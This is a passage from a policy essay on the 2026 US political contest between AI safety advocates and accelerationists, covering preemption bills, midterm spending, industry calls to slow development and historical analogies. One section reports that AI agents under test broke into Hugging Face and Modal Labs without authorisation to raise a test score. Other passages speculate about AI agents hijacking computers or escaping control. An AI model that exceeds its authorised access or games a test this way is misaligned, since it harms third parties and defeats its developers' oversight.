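- June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill with a three-year freeze on state AI laws. A letter from 203 state legislators in 42 states opposed the freeze.
- July 2026: the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws. The same month, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

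None of these attempts had produced a statute by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state law, and the courts have not yet settled the question.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a compromise. It would require developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations to undergo independent audits and report incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws remain in force. Broadband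 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) calls the proposal a setback for the industry, which would still face different rules in different states.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, but its complaint about conflicting state rules does not. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel that small firms might withdraw from states where compliance became too difficult. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia replied, "three years is a lifetime in AI". Schruers also said he did not want preemption "for its own sake". If he means it, part of the industry might accept fairly strict national rules in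 exchange for uniformity.

The condition therefore holds for both sides, but unevenly. Safety advocates have won disclosure laws and a register of auditors, but no pause and no required audits. Accelerationists have failed to override the states, but inaction in Congress hurts them much less than it hurts safety advocates. The condition is easy to meet, because most democracies hear most groups but give few of them everything they ask for. It explains why both sides still have venues in which to campaign, but not how long they will keep campaigning.

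### What the AI money won in November

AI groups spent heavily in the midterms, but the results are weaker evidence about AI than either side claims. The pro-industry network Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, the pro-regulation network, says it spent more than $63 million. Both figures are well above ynet's count, probably because they cover more kinds of spending and more races.

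Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, with two of the races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Leading the Future won a much larger share of its races, but many were for safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Fairshake, the crypto industry super PAC that pioneered the approach, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. A few days before the election, just 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

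In five competitive races covered by Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, a candidate's party predicted the result better than the views of the AI group that paid for the advertisements. Four of the five Republicans backed by AI groups lost, and the only Democrat won. In South Carolina, Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that promotes data centres. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Republicans backed by Leading the Future also lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the winning Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, while Public First spent $857,426 on his Republican opponent. Public First also backed Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator in Nebraska, who won.

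Other issues could easily account for that. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, but the poll can't show how many would have voted differently without those issues.

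Ballot measures are better evidence because they have no party label. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. This shows deep hostility to data centres, but not whether the same voters want frontier models to be tested.

Party affiliation can't explain the result of the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The victory then helped the safety side, in a small-scale example of mutual mobilisation. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised safety advocates, and that Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after strong objections from OpenAI's employees. Ron Conway, Leading the Future's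 only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

Some candidates it helped did not adopt its position either. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the main beneficiaries of its spending, wants federal "guardrails".

Still, accelerationists need fewer votes in Congress than safety advocates do, because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) gives Democrats at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Democrats can also block any preemption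 law they dislike. Unless the president agrees to a compromise, neither side is likely to achieve its main aim in Washington before 2029.

That would be a stalemate only at the federal level, since states may continue to pass laws. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

### Which of the AI codings could change?

The coding for partisan sorting is the most likely to change soon. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reports that Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania won by running against data centres or the AI industry. The White House has also pushed the issue toward a partisan split. When Leading the Future hired a Democratic strategist in 2025, a person familiar with Trump's thinking called it "a slap in the face". But Fiefia, whose bill the White House opposed, beat a sitting Republican senator in a Utah primary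 by 69.5% to 30.5%. A Texas Republican co-chairs the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties.

Leading the Future has tried to avoid siding with one party by running partisan ads for candidates of both. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praises McAdams for fighting "MAGA" and another that promotes a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". An advertiser would do this if it thought voters cared about party and that neither party yet owned the AI issue.

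A vote on the FRONTIER Act would be a good test of party sorting. Obernolte has not accepted Trahan's changes, and she may go ahead without him. If nearly all Republicans then vote against the bill, and Republicans like Fiefia begin to lose primaries, the rating for sorting should change from "partly" to "present". If several dozen Republicans vote for it, the rating should stay at "partly".

Coding accelerationism's independent constituency as "absent" undervalues its unpaid supporters, but they could not replace what the donors provide. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, so those supporters may soon have to do more themselves. The coding should rise to "partly" if the people on Build American AI's list go to hearings or give their own money after the advertising stops.

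The safety camp rates only "partly" for having an independent constituency because its own marchers are few and its larger allies have other priorities. Those allies are starting to get what they want. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. A California law sponsored by the state's labour federation bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* explains. The safety camp will have a fully independent constituency if unions and local groups still campaign for tests of frontier models after winning these protections. Otherwise, it will again have only a few hundred marchers and its donors.

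Their departure would also count as partial satisfaction. The White House accord and California's auditor laws are concessions too, but they have not visibly reduced protest, so that row is marked "partly". If a federal audit law passed and donations and marches then shrank, the rating would change to "present".

The two sides' election funds look fairly balanced, but the balance is fragile. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Leading the Future received $125 million in donations and Public First Action, the non-profit linked to the Public First network, received $80 million. Half of the $80 million came from Anthropic, which has said that money it gave the group may not be used on elections. The balance would shift toward Leading the Future if Anthropic stopped giving, or toward Public First Action if the donors who left Leading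 the Future stayed away in 2028. Leading the Future says it will spend again that year, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

The coding for open venues would drop to "partly" if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its original preemption clause. States could still regulate how businesses use AI and protect children from chatbots, but they would lose most of their power over the dangers that worry safety advocates. Trahan's version would leave the coding unchanged.

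The tobacco files showed that companies had deceived the public about a danger they understood. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face gave critics evidence of danger, but not of that kind of deception. Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. If internal documents showed executives hiding a serious risk, this row would change to "present". Documents could also hurt the safety camp, for example if they showed Anthropic dictating the policies of the groups it funds.

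The rating for moral identity depends on people outside the two camps. It would change to "present" if many voters began to rank AI among their most important issues and gave the same answers from one survey to the next.

### What follows if AI sorts by party, or doesn't

If opinion on AI divides along party lines, the contest will probably last for decades, and policy will swing with elections. A party that controlled Congress and the White House could require audits or even a pause, and its successor could repeal the law four years later. In the meantime, Democratic states would tighten their rules and Republican states would compete for data centres. Accelerationism might gain the following it lacks, because Republican voters could defend its position out of party loyalty. Safety advocates would gain a reliable ally in the Democrats but lose Republicans such as Fiefia, and Congress can't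 override a veto without Republican votes.

If views on AI don't divide along party lines, a compromise like the FRONTIER Act is much more likely. Large companies would get more uniform rules, moderate safety advocates would get audits and incident reports, and many people in both camps would have less reason to campaign. Lawyers, auditors and lobbyists would continue the dispute, with occasional scandals. Advocates of a pause would lose most of their moderate allies but could regain them after a serious accident, especially if the audits had missed the danger.

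If accelerationism instead never gains an independent constituency, it could still delay federal rules for years, because a small number of senators can block a bill and donors can reach them cheaply. It would do badly in ballot measures and crowded local hearings, as it did in 2026. Because its strength would also depend on AI profits, a crash in AI investment could shut down its organisations within an election cycle or two, unless conservative donors who dislike regulation in general took over, as they did after Wise Use.

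If the safety camp is the side without one, the contest could end sooner. Its donors could lose interest, and its allies could settle for cheaper electricity and job protections. Politicians would then face little pressure over frontier models.

The worst combination for safety advocates would be an electorate divided by party over AI and few committed supporters of their own. AI would then get news coverage at every election, but Democratic leaders would decide which parts of the issue to fight for, and opposing data centres is much more popular than campaigning on extinction risk.

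## Where do all four analogies break down?

All four analogies break down when applied to the AI industry and its technology. Leaders of the biggest AI companies publicly agree with much of the safety movement's warning. AI is also changing fast enough to cause political crises by itself, and perhaps to end the contest. Both differences have at least partial precedents.

### Companies that share the warning

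Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also supported a pause, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop together.

On 28 July, employees of competing AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 had signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down, in case the world needed them, but they did not ask any company to slow down. They reasoned that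 no company or country wants to slow down alone while its rivals continue.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, but most of their employees did not sign it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count in which signers make up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google and DeepMind's. These percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

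The Decoder points out that the signers also disagreed with one another. One OpenAI employee promised accelerationist followers to fight any permanent pause, while another thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the statement was too soft. In response to its opening claim that a better future was "not guaranteed", he said that if engineers disagreed this badly about the safety of a bridge, someone would close it at once. The vague wording probably let many people sign who would have refused a stronger text.

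Amodei went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted an extra year or two for safety research, not a halt to training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
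2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". According to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supports independent auditors, but that David Sacks, a technology investor, questions Amodei's motives.

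Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days before the essay appeared. President Trump also rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back.

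The companies' political money is divided too. Anthropic funds Public First Action, and OpenAI's president helped fund its main opponent, Leading the Future. Anthropic also disagrees with many accelerationists about federal preemption. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei meant them as a minimum and opposed a broad ban on state laws.

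This makes it harder to say who is on which side. OpenAI endorsed the July statement, and its president paid for campaigns against candidates who wanted stricter rules. Safety advocates gain witnesses whom nobody can dismiss as ignorant of the technology, but they must decide how far to trust people who are still building systems they call dangerous.

### Who gains from the rules?

Critics with very different views of regulation doubt that AI companies should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but thinks this is a reason for government to regulate the companies instead of trusting them to regulate themselves. He points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow and was preparing to go public, though he allows that Amodei may be sincere.

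The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that new rules would protect large companies because small ones could not afford to comply. The article also questions whether the evaluators are independent, saying that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large would have a strong reason to please its client, although a company that wanted only a favorable evaluation could surely get one for less.

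Philip Morris is the best historical precedent for an industry leader that asked for regulation. It joined other tobacco companies in suing the FDA over the agency's first attempt to regulate cigarettes. In 2000 it began campaigning for FDA regulation, but "on its own terms", as Ruth Malone puts it in UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). Malone and her colleague Patricia McDaniel found in the company's files that it hoped to look responsible, separate itself from other cigarette makers and divide public health groups. Its market research had found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes could be safe.

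Rivals suspected another motive. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and a law restricting advertising would make it hard for competitors to catch up. In Oneindia (2007), an analyst says that Reynolds American did not want to be "stuck at 10 per cent market share with Camel". Some opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009 by 79 votes to 17 in the Senate and 307 to 97 in the House. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, welcomed it as "tough but reasonable", according to CSP Daily News.

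Tobacco-control campaigners were divided over the result. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) lists real gains: the FDA could now order companies to reduce nicotine and other harmful ingredients, states could restrict tobacco marketing, and packs would carry large graphic warnings. But the FDA could not ban cigarettes or remove all their nicotine, and products already on sale by February 2007 did not need its approval. Tobacco companies received non-voting seats on the agency's scientific committee, and states could not set their own product standards. The paper argues that even a perfect law would have helped the market leader by preserving the status quo, and that this one also let the company call its products "FDA regulated".

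They compare the 2009 law with a compromise from 1965, when Congress required a health warning on cigarette packs and, in return, stopped states from controlling cigarette advertising. The warnings did little for smokers and later helped the companies defend themselves in court. A safety advocate can learn from this to check which powers a company wants the government to give up in exchange for its support. A federal AI law that required audits but prevented states from requiring stronger ones could repeat the mistake of 1965.

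On Karpf's account, Anthropic leads its market, as Philip Morris did. But Philip Morris's rival Reynolds fought a law that it expected to protect Marlboro, whereas Anthropic's rivals Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported a slower pace that might preserve Anthropic's lead. Either they think the danger is serious or they expect to benefit too. The second explanation fits the complaint about a cartel, since small companies and developers of freely available models would bear much of the burden. It would also explain Huang's dissent, because Nvidia sells chips to all of them.

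Tobacco and AI companies also conceded the danger at very different times. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* reports that Philip Morris told a Senate committee in October 1997 that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". Tobacco companies had denied it throughout the 1980s, and Philip Morris changed course after severe legal losses. Some founders of AI companies warned about AI before any court or regulator forced them to, and their claims go beyond what most scientists accept. Their warnings are therefore better evidence of sincerity than Philip Morris's admission, but a sincere executive can still prefer rules that suit his company.

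A company mainly worried about disaster should accept a legal limit on its own most advanced models even when smaller rivals are exempt, while one mainly worried about competition should prefer paperwork that every firm must complete. Allowing evaluators to publish unfavourable findings would be some evidence that a company is mainly worried about disaster, but accepting a binding limit while in the lead would be much stronger evidence.

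### Decades of politics, months of progress

Activists in the abortion conflict had 49 years between Roe and Dobbs to recruit, lose, change tactics and try again. Abortion technology changed in those years, especially when pills became common, but the dispute was still about whether a woman could end a pregnancy. AI activists may face a very different technology at each election.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reported that this length was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double six times in a two-year term of the House of Representatives, a 64-fold increase. If models could do tasks that take a person two days when the term began, they could do tasks that take about six months of work by the end.

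The trend may not last that long, and the latest readings are uncertain because METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that reaches six months on this scale would also still fail half the time on tasks of that length. It would need a lot of supervision, so employers couldn't simply use it to replace someone for six months.

Another measure relates more directly to the worry about self-improvement. Anthropic says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. According to Fortune, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. These are the company's own figures, and the increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, because engineers may write code they once would have skipped when writing it takes less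 effort.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports doubts that self-improving AI is near, and there are good reasons for them. Writing code is only part of AI research, which also depends on good ideas, scarce chips and slow experiments. Even a very capable model would spread slowly through hospitals, courts and factories, where people have to change procedures and accept legal responsibility.

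If economists who expect less from AI are right, politicians will have more time. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, known for doubting AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. Several national elections would take place in that time. If Acemoglu is right, both camps will have time to learn from their defeats, as abortion activists did.

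If the faster forecasts of AI progress are right, laws could be out of date before they took effect. The 2009 tobacco law shows how long even a popular proposal can take. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* traces it to bills first introduced in the Congress of 2003 and 2004. The Senate passed a version in 2004 and the House in 2008, but the two chambers did not agree until 2009. Glantz and his co-authors complained that its terms dated from a time when Republicans looked likely to dominate government for years, and the politics had changed by 2009. Cigarettes had not changed during the delay, but an AI law delayed for as long might set tests for models that nobody used any more.

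In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared slow political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Three months later, he cited the slowness of legislation as a reason for voluntary standards while Congress worked on a law. The argument is reasonable for measures that companies can adopt immediately, such as outside evaluators. It is weaker as a reason to trust those companies with the pace of AI development, because any of them could abandon a voluntary limit if it fell behind.

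The nuclear freeze is the strongest counterexample to the claim that movements can't keep up. It grew from Forsberg's proposal to the Central Park rally in 26 months. Politicians also moved quickly in 2026, when the White House accord came ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But the rally did not produce a freeze, and the accord is voluntary. Binding rules usually take longer than spreading alarm or getting promises from governments.

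Rapid AI progress would also leave less time for each side to mobilise in response to the other, which happened many times in the abortion conflict. If AI systems could do most AI research by 2028, the two camps would have had only one more national election after the 2026 midterms. A movement might still be recovering from its first serious defeat when the systems it had hoped to prevent arrived. Safety advocates would have good reason to accept an imperfect law early instead of waiting for a better Congress, even though early compromises hurt anti-tobacco campaigners.

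### Accidents caused by the technology

Court rulings and elections were the main critical events in the abortion conflict, whereas some of the important events in the AI contest have come from the AI systems themselves.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had also broken into at least one other company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to get a higher score on a test. The break-ins, which nobody had authorised, were the most prominent of several incidents that year in which AI agents went beyond what their developers had allowed.

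Altman, whom Axios describes as a leading supporter of acceleration, said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused some of its training, and Altman said companies might have to slow development while society prepared for more capable models. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared a week after the disclosure. Early in September, the legislators who led the writing of three state AI safety laws called the agents' behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and urged the companies to coordinate a slower pace until safety research had caught up. They had already passed the laws they wanted in their own states, so their appeal suggests they didn't expect those laws to be enough.

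Anthropic had called for a conditional pause the month before the incident, so the idea of a slowdown was not new. But Amodei later gave the incident and the speed of recent progress as his two reasons for writing the September essay.

The reaction only partly fits countermovement theory. Accelerationists kept fighting regulation, and their super PACs spent heavily in the autumn, but Altman moved towards the safety camp. A company that loses control of its own AI agents has reason to fear further accidents as well as regulation.

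Three Mile Island is a closer precedent than anything in the four cases. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant partly melted down. Nobody died as a direct result, but the accident confirmed what anti-nuclear campaigners had been saying and brought many people to their protests. Federal regulators tightened safety rules, and for decades American utilities ordered no new reactors. The accident doesn't fully explain the lack of orders, because high costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already led utilities to cancel orders.

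The July incident resembles it in several ways. It was alarming but caused no known deaths, it gave existing critics a vivid example, and experts could disagree about how close it had come to something worse. But the industry's response was far milder. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training on its latest model for a little over two weeks and began releasing it in September. A nuclear plant needs a licence and takes many years to build, so a frightened regulator or investor has many chances to stop it, whereas an AI company can put a finished model on sale within days.

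AI accidents may also be easier to miss. People near Three Mile Island learned within days that something had gone wrong at the plant. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the police several days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan. An incident that stayed inside the company responsible might never become public. This is a good reason to require companies by law to report incidents, because voters can't respond to accidents they don't hear about.

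An accident also affected one of the four historical cases. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, seven months after the Wise Use conference in Reno, and the spill set back the campaign to drill in the Arctic refuge. But the spill was a side effect of moving oil, and the dispute over drilling was not about whether a technology might pursue its own goals. AI safety advocates had warned that AI systems might do things their makers did not intend, so the July incident is direct evidence for part of their case. It isn't evidence that such systems could permanently escape human control, because people detected and stopped the attack.

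Accelerationists can reasonably treat the incident as a computer security failure caused by a badly designed test. Safety advocates can answer that a company with OpenAI's resources should have known how to design a good one. If better security prevents further incidents, the political effect will probably fade, as public alarm did after earlier industrial accidents. If incidents continue despite better security, the safety advocates' explanation will become much more convincing.

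### When politics does not decide the outcome

A stalemate can last only while the two sides still have something to fight over. Abortion, public land and smoking all met that condition, because no matter how the courts ruled, women still had unwanted pregnancies and companies still had reasons to log forests or sell cigarettes.

The development of AI might itself end the dispute or remove much of the reason for it. If a system far more capable than people escaped control, there might be no legislature left to debate the issue. If researchers found a reliable way to keep such systems safe, and outsiders could verify it, much of the safety movement would have no reason to continue. If progress stopped for fifteen years, warnings about superintelligence would attract few donors, although disputes about jobs and data centres could remain.

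Suppose there is a fixed chance, *p*, that one of these things ends the contest in any given year. The chance that it lasts *n* years is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 2%, the contest has about a 67% chance of lasting 20 years and a 37% chance of lasting 49, the time from Roe to Dobbs. If *p* is 5%, those chances fall to 36% and 8%. These values of *p* are only examples, since nobody knows the real one, but even a small yearly chance makes a contest as long as the abortion conflict much less likely, however evenly matched the two sides are.

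The value of *p* also depends partly on politics. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. A successful pause would make an early catastrophe less likely, and could therefore prolong the contest. Deadlock in Congress would make an early catastrophe more likely, and could shorten the contest, if companies used the time to build more dangerous systems. A stalemate over AI is therefore less stable than the one over the 1872 mining law. Mining companies did not become much more powerful every few months during the decades when Congress left that law alone.

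Sceptics of rapid progress reject the premise. If AI is an important but ordinary technology, no model will suddenly take power or make politics irrelevant. Progress will still depend on money, electricity and customers, and governments will have time to respond to problems one by one. In that case *p* is close to zero, and the usual political causes of a long contest matter again. They can add that people have often expected a new technology to transform everything within a few years, and that its builders have an interest in making it sound powerful.

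A warning Amodei made in September will help test this disagreement. He said that within six to twelve months, sufficiently powerful AI agents with harmful goals could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If nothing close to this has happened by September 2027, sceptics can cite a failed warning. Amodei could reply that he described only what might happen, or that better safeguards had prevented it. A few serious attacks by AI agents would strengthen his case, even if they caused much less damage than he feared.

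The nuclear freeze is again the closest precedent, because a nuclear war could have ended that contest suddenly. Campaigners and officials lived with that possibility and still behaved much like people in other political fights, gathering signatures and counting votes in the House. Ordinary politics was still worthwhile, but no one in 1982 could have safely predicted a fifty-year debate from the balance of votes in Congress.

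## How much can four historical cases tell us?

Four historical cases can show how a contest between a movement and its opponents might develop, but we can't use them to estimate how likely the AI contest is to end in stalemate. There are too few cases, they are almost entirely American, and people remember them because their conflicts were highly visible. Campaigners also tend to cite whichever case suits their side. Larger studies and experiments support some parts of countermovement theory and cast doubt on others.

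### Four cases and eight features

Only one of the four contests, the Wise Use fight over public land, ended close to a policy stalemate. Even if the four were a random sample of all such contests, one stalemate in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to about 81%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

The comparison of features has a similar weakness, because it covered eight features in only four cases and one could fit by chance. Partisan sorting was strong in the two contests whose activists stayed in politics longest, abortion and Wise Use, and weak or absent in the other two. If a coin toss had decided whether each feature was present in each case, any one feature would have a 1 in 16 chance of being present in those two contests and absent in the others. The chance that at least one of the eight would fit this pattern is 1 − (15/16)^8, or about 40%. There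 is also a plausible reason for partisan sorting to matter, since a party can keep a cause going after defeats, but its value as a predictor would have to be tested on other contests.

The four cases also overlap. Arnold and Gottlieb's Wise Use centre joined a coalition that RJ Reynolds had secretly organised, and Reagan's officials discussed using abortion to win back Catholics who supported the nuclear freeze. The same Congress, courts and two political parties shaped all four contests, so the cases provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would.

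*Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (Harris, 2019) gives a good reason for studying the United States: abortion has been more prominent there than elsewhere, so both movements were probably larger and left more to study. But choosing a case for its prominence also favours countries where the conflict lasted. Ireland repealed its constitutional ban in a single referendum in 2018, and someone who had studied only Ireland might expect such conflicts to end with a vote.

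The date of the study matters too. Harris began his research believing the anti-abortion movement had mostly failed, and expected to find tactics that other movements should avoid. Less than three years after he published, the movement achieved its main aim with the Dobbs ruling.

### Conflicts that nobody remembers

Sociologists call one version of this problem "selection on the dependent variable", or choosing cases because they have the outcome you want to explain. McAdam says in *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?* that his field has done this for decades by studying major movements and ignoring places where nothing happened.

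He and Hilary Boudet tried the opposite approach. They chose 20 American communities that faced proposals for energy projects with significant environmental risks, whether or not anyone had objected. Only one community produced an opposition movement, and it accounted for 24 of the study's 28 protests. None of the 28 led to an arrest, an injury or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project for the jobs. McAdam and Boudet's *Putting Social Movements in their Place* (2012) remarks that a newcomer who read only the research on movements might imagine American communities "awash in protest activity".

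Even this result depends on what counts as a movement. *To Act or Not to Act*, which also examined 20 communities facing large energy projects, found movements in 10 of them. The two studies are so similar in design that much of the difference probably comes from how they define a movement.

Counts of data centre disputes have the same gap. Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so its total leaves out towns that approve projects without a dispute.

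Lobbying in Washington is just as uneven. In *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, Baumgartner and Leech (2001) used more than 19,000 lobbying reports to examine a random sample of 137 issues. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, while eight issues involved more than 300. The 5% of issues with the most lobbying accounted for over 45% of the total, and the half with the least accounted for less than 3%. Abortion and tobacco are the sort of issue that would fall in the top 5%.

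Suppose, as a made-up example, that 100 policy conflicts begin. Twenty become long stalemates and the other 80 end within a few years. Long stalemates stay in the news, so 10 of the 20 become famous, but only 5 of the 80 shorter conflicts do. Someone who studies only the 15 famous conflicts will find that 10 of them, or 67%, became long stalemates, although the true rate is 20%.

More generally, let *s* be the share of stalemates among all conflicts, *a* the chance that a stalemate becomes famous, and *b* the chance that a shorter conflict does. The share of stalemates among famous conflicts is then *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*), which equals *s* only if *a* = *b*.

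If people remember quick victories better than stalemates, the error is in the opposite direction. Harris notes that most case studies written for animal advocates examine successful movements and treat their use of a tactic as evidence that it works. But people may forget a victory that came early enough, because the technology looks doomed in hindsight. For example, few people listing great political conflicts would think of the dispute over a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. In 2021 the researchers planned to test equipment for it in Sweden. Environmental groups and the Saami Council objected, the university's advisory committee postponed the test, and the experiment never took place.

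The four cases also leave out movements that met no organised opposition, and those movements did not necessarily win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues and found that 60% of lobbying campaigns failed to change policy. One reason, noted in a review from the Cato Institute, is that groups defending existing policy often don't need to mobilise at all. So if Congress passes no AI law for several years, accelerationists may deserve little of the credit.

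### Each side's favourite precedent

Critics of the AI industry often compare it to the tobacco industry. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), for example, Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compare how technology and tobacco companies have funded academic research. The comparison is a useful warning that companies can pay for expert support. It fits less well when critics use it to suggest that AI companies have hidden the main danger, because several of their founders warned about it before they had much to sell.

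Advocates of a pause prefer the nuclear freeze as an analogy. Irreplaceable cites the 1982 rally on its campaign page, but neither the American nor the Soviet government ever adopted the freeze proposal.

Accelerationists cite nuclear power as a case where caution did harm. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen says the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a risky technology until they know more about it, prevented the large-scale use of civilian nuclear power. He thinks this may have been the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that the founders of effective accelerationism also object to caution, arguing that people will learn about AI only by building it. The founders say they support work to make AI reliable and object mainly to letting fear guide innovation.

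The complaint about nuclear power has some merit, because where coal plants produced the electricity instead, their smoke killed people even in normal operation. But a reactor accident can't kill everyone, and some safety advocates think an AI accident could. An accelerationist who uses the comparison needs to explain why those advocates are wrong.

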